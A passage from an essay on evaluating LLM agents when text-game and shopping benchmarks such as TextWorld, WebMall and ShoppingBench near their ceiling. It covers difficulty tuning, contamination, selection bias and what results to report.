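Even the 18 points are uncertain. *TALES* repeats each game five times and reports a standard deviation of 2.8 points across runs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TextWorld. Since the model always got full marks on the other nine games, all of that variation comes from level 10, where it amounts to about 28 points, so the standard error of a five-run average on that level is about 12.5 points. Level 10 is also a single game, so more runs would not show how the models do on other games of that size.

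The best models have since reached the ceiling on these games. In the later results on Microsoft's *tale suite* page, o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, earned 100% of the TextWorld points at both medium and high reasoning effort. Newer frontier models presumably do about as well. Scores still vary widely among smaller models, with Qwen3-32B at 79.5%, GPT-4.1-mini at 62.1% and Qwen2.5-7B at 27.7%.

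So a researcher comparing current frontier models needs games well beyond level 10, and should generate many at each setting instead of one.

### Finding the right difficulty

A game's nominal level doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is for a particular model. Llama 3.3 70B scored 25% on level 2 of the cooking games, 100% on levels 3 and 4, 0% on level 5, and 100% on level 6. Fifteen of the 34 models scored exactly 25% on level 2. They seem to have all made the same mistake, such as ruining the ingredient early on. Only a trial run will show where a set of games separates agents.

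*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for decisions that models make with little or no reasoning, has a useful routine for environments that are too easy. Its developers flag an environment if random choices succeed in at least 20% of episodes, or if models generally succeed in at least 90%. They then remove some of the help or shorten the step limit, and run a script to confirm that the task can still be completed. For some mazes and puzzles, they set the limit at twice the length of the shortest solution. The same rule would cut the limit for the nine-command bedroom quest from 50 to 18.

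A tighter step limit is easy to apply, but it shifts the test from whether an agent can win towards how directly it wins. The script doesn't fully protect against an unfair limit, because if it follows a known solution, it only shows that someone who knows the map can win. An agent that has to search may need far more steps. A better check for a maze is a simple explorer that starts without the map and tries each exit in turn. If the explorer often runs out of steps, the limit may be testing luck.

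Text adventures written for people are much harder than generated ones. The o3 agents that scored 100% on TextWorld earned about 16% of the points in Jericho, a collection of such games in the same Microsoft suite. However, the reachable maximum on Jericho is below 100%. According to *TALES*, even an agent that follows a complete walkthrough earns only 57% of the points within the 100-step limit.

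*TextQuests* (2025) also uses human-written games. It replaces their built-in scores with checkpoints for essential puzzles, because those scores were a poor measure of how much of a game an agent had completed. In mid-2025 the best model, Grok 4, made 31.2% progress without clues and 61.4% with them.

The drawback is that models may have read the solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named *Zork* in its reasoning while playing, which led the *TALES* team to suspect that it and other models had trained on transcripts of the game. Even so, the top agents earned no more than half of the 29.1% of *Zork*'s points that a walkthrough earns within 100 steps. A newly generated TextWorld game can't have appeared in training data, although similar games may have.

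A game written from scratch avoids the problem but may not stay hard for long. A LessWrong post from August 2026, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, describes a dungeon with only ten rooms, three keys and a room that the player rotates with a crank. The author built it in April as a personal test for new models, and an agent using Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve it, about four months later.

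### Changing the benchmark

Prompted agents still have room to improve on WebShop, but agents trained on it are getting close to the highest achievable score. Two newer shopping benchmarks have tasks that go beyond finding one matching product in one shop.

WebMall has 91 tasks spread over four electronics shops, which stock a total of 4,421 offers and describe the same products differently. An agent may have to find every offer for a particular processor, the cheapest phone across all four shops, or a component that fits a given motherboard. A task counts as complete only if the agent returns every correct offer and no others. The benchmark first appeared in 2025, but the current results are for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The table gives completion rates for agents that read a structured text version of each page. Agents marked "with notes" could also save information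 between steps.

| Task group | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with notes | Qwen 3.6 Plus with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific product | 69.3% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Cheapest product | 54.4% | 63.3% | 54.4% |
| Vague request | 64.4% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Cart and checkout | 100% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Whole purchase | 62.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Peeters and colleagues say that the best agents stay below 65% on cheapest-product and vague-request tasks, but a different agent is best on each. Notes raised GPT-5.4's score on cheapest-product tasks and lowered it on vague-request tasks. GPT-5.4 is already at the ceiling on the cart and checkout tasks.

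Running the plain GPT-5.4 agent on the whole benchmark costs about $36 and takes a little over three hours if it does one task at a time. That is cheap, but with only 91 tasks, if two agents get different results on a quarter of them, only a gap of about 15 points or more is likely to be detectable. GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-4.1's completion rate by more than 10% in every configuration, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the headroom may already be smaller than the table shows.

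*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 900 test requests and more than 2.5 million products from the online retailer Lazada. The hardest requests give the agent a budget and a voucher. For example, the voucher might take 10% off orders above 83, up to a maximum discount of 10. The agent must find several products that fit the descriptions and work out whether the discounted total is within the budget.

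GPT-4.1 had the highest success rate of the 17 untrained models, at 48.2% overall and 30.4% on the voucher and budget requests. These results are from 2025, and current models would probably score higher. Wang and colleagues raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 18.0% to 48.7% by training it on GPT-4.1's successful episodes and then with reinforcement learning. They describe this as surpassing GPT-4.1, but the trained model completed only four more tasks (438 against 434). It did better than GPT-4.1 on three of the four types of request and much worse on the fourth, which requires outside knowledge (46.7% against 62.0%).

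ShoppingBench also has measurement problems. An agent gets full credit only if its chosen product's title is similar enough to the target's, so it can fail by choosing a suitable product that the seller named differently. Wang and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4.1's failures by hand and found enough cases of this general kind to make "metric issue" a separate category. The knowledge requests also rely on live web search, whose results change over time. Nobody has measured the highest achievable score as thoroughly as was done for WebShop with the choice oracle, so a score of 48% could be closer to that maximum than it appears.

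Changing or replacing a benchmark makes new results harder to compare with older ones. Epoch AI, a research group, changed a setting in a benchmark based on a card game and reran only three of the older models, so the scores of the others may not be directly comparable with new ones. A team that switches benchmarks can reduce this problem by running two or three agents on both the old and the new one.

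### Whether to keep the saturated games

A test that every agent passes can still reveal problems in the software around a model. If a strong model scores 0% on games that similar models always win, that software is probably the cause, as when a safety filter blocked Google's Gemini models in *BALROG*.

*TALES* uses an even simpler game in this way. In Simon Says with Memory, the agent receives a list of commands at the start and has to repeat them in order. Scores on this game correlate strongly with scores on the rest of the suite (r = 0.83). Most of the leading models scored near the maximum on the hardest version, but o1 did not, even though it scored 97.8% on the cooking games. Something odd had evidently happened with o1, and it would have been hard to notice without such an easy test.

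Easy games also suit small models and early trials of a method. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) tests saving computation by switching a model between levels of numerical precision. It uses cooking games with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Half the games have a two-ingredient recipe and six rooms, and the other half have three ingredients and only a kitchen. The paper gives the generator's settings, the random seeds (1001 to 1600 for training and 1 to 100 for testing) and the limit of 50 model calls per episode. Anyone with the same version of the generator should be able to recreate the games, which isn't possible for most published TextWorld scores.

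The main argument against keeping near-ceiling benchmarks is that people can misread the results. A table in which two methods both score 99% looks like evidence that they are equally good, and including a near-ceiling benchmark in an average shrinks the differences found on the others. A second benchmark also makes a paper look more thorough, even if every method was bound to do well on it. The runs also use time and money that could go into more WebShop tasks or more training runs.

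It seems best to keep a small set of saturated tasks and report the results as a check, without including them in any average or ranking the agents that pass. The full set is worth running only if some of the agents are likely to fail.

### Choosing tasks without favouring a method

Dropping tasks that every agent solves is reasonable, but selecting tasks by the results of the agents being compared can produce a false gain. Suppose two identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving any of 200 tasks. A researcher runs the old agent, keeps the roughly 100 tasks it failed as a "hard subset", and runs the new agent on those. The new agent solves about 50 of them, so the paper reports a rise from 0% to 50% even though the new agent is no better.

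Rerunning the old agent on the same subset would expose the error, because it would also solve about 50. It is safer to choose tasks using models outside the comparison, fix the list, and then run both agents from scratch. A researcher who tries several difficulty settings should report all of them, including those where the new method scored lower.

### A decision procedure and a results table

1. Run the existing agent before the new one and count its failures. Fewer than six is too few for the success rate to show a significant improvement.
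2. Read the failed episodes. Fix any faults in the tasks or the surrounding program, then estimate the reachable maximum.
3. If the new method is meant to save steps or money, keep the tasks and make that the main measure.
4. If it is meant to make the agent more capable, generate harder games. Adjust them with other models until those models win roughly half, then fix the seeds and run both agents.
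5. If even the hardest practical games are too easy, or don't involve the skill in question, change the benchmark and run a few agents on both.
6. Keep some of the old games as a check.

The table below lists what to report. The example values are for GPT-4o (the old agent) and GPT-5 (the new one) and use the results from Huang and colleagues. An author can replace the last two columns.

| What to report | TextWorld | WebShop |
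|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 200 | 200 |
| Settings | Short quests, command list shown; seeds not given | Number of products not given |
| Step limit | 50 | 50 |
| Reachable maximum | 100% | Roughly the high eighties, from the oracle on other requests |
| Successes, old agent | 199 (95% interval 97.2–99.9%) | 38 (14.2–25.0%) |
| Successes, new agent | 200 (98.1–100%) | 78 (32.5–45.9%) |
| Solved only by the new agent / only by the old | 1 / 0 | Not given |
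| Exact paired p-value | 1.00 | Below 0.001 for any possible split |
| Second measure, chosen in advance | Commands used in games both won: not given | Task score: not given |
| Runs per task | 1 | 1 |
| Training runs per method | None | None |
| Where the task-by-task results are | Not given | Not given |
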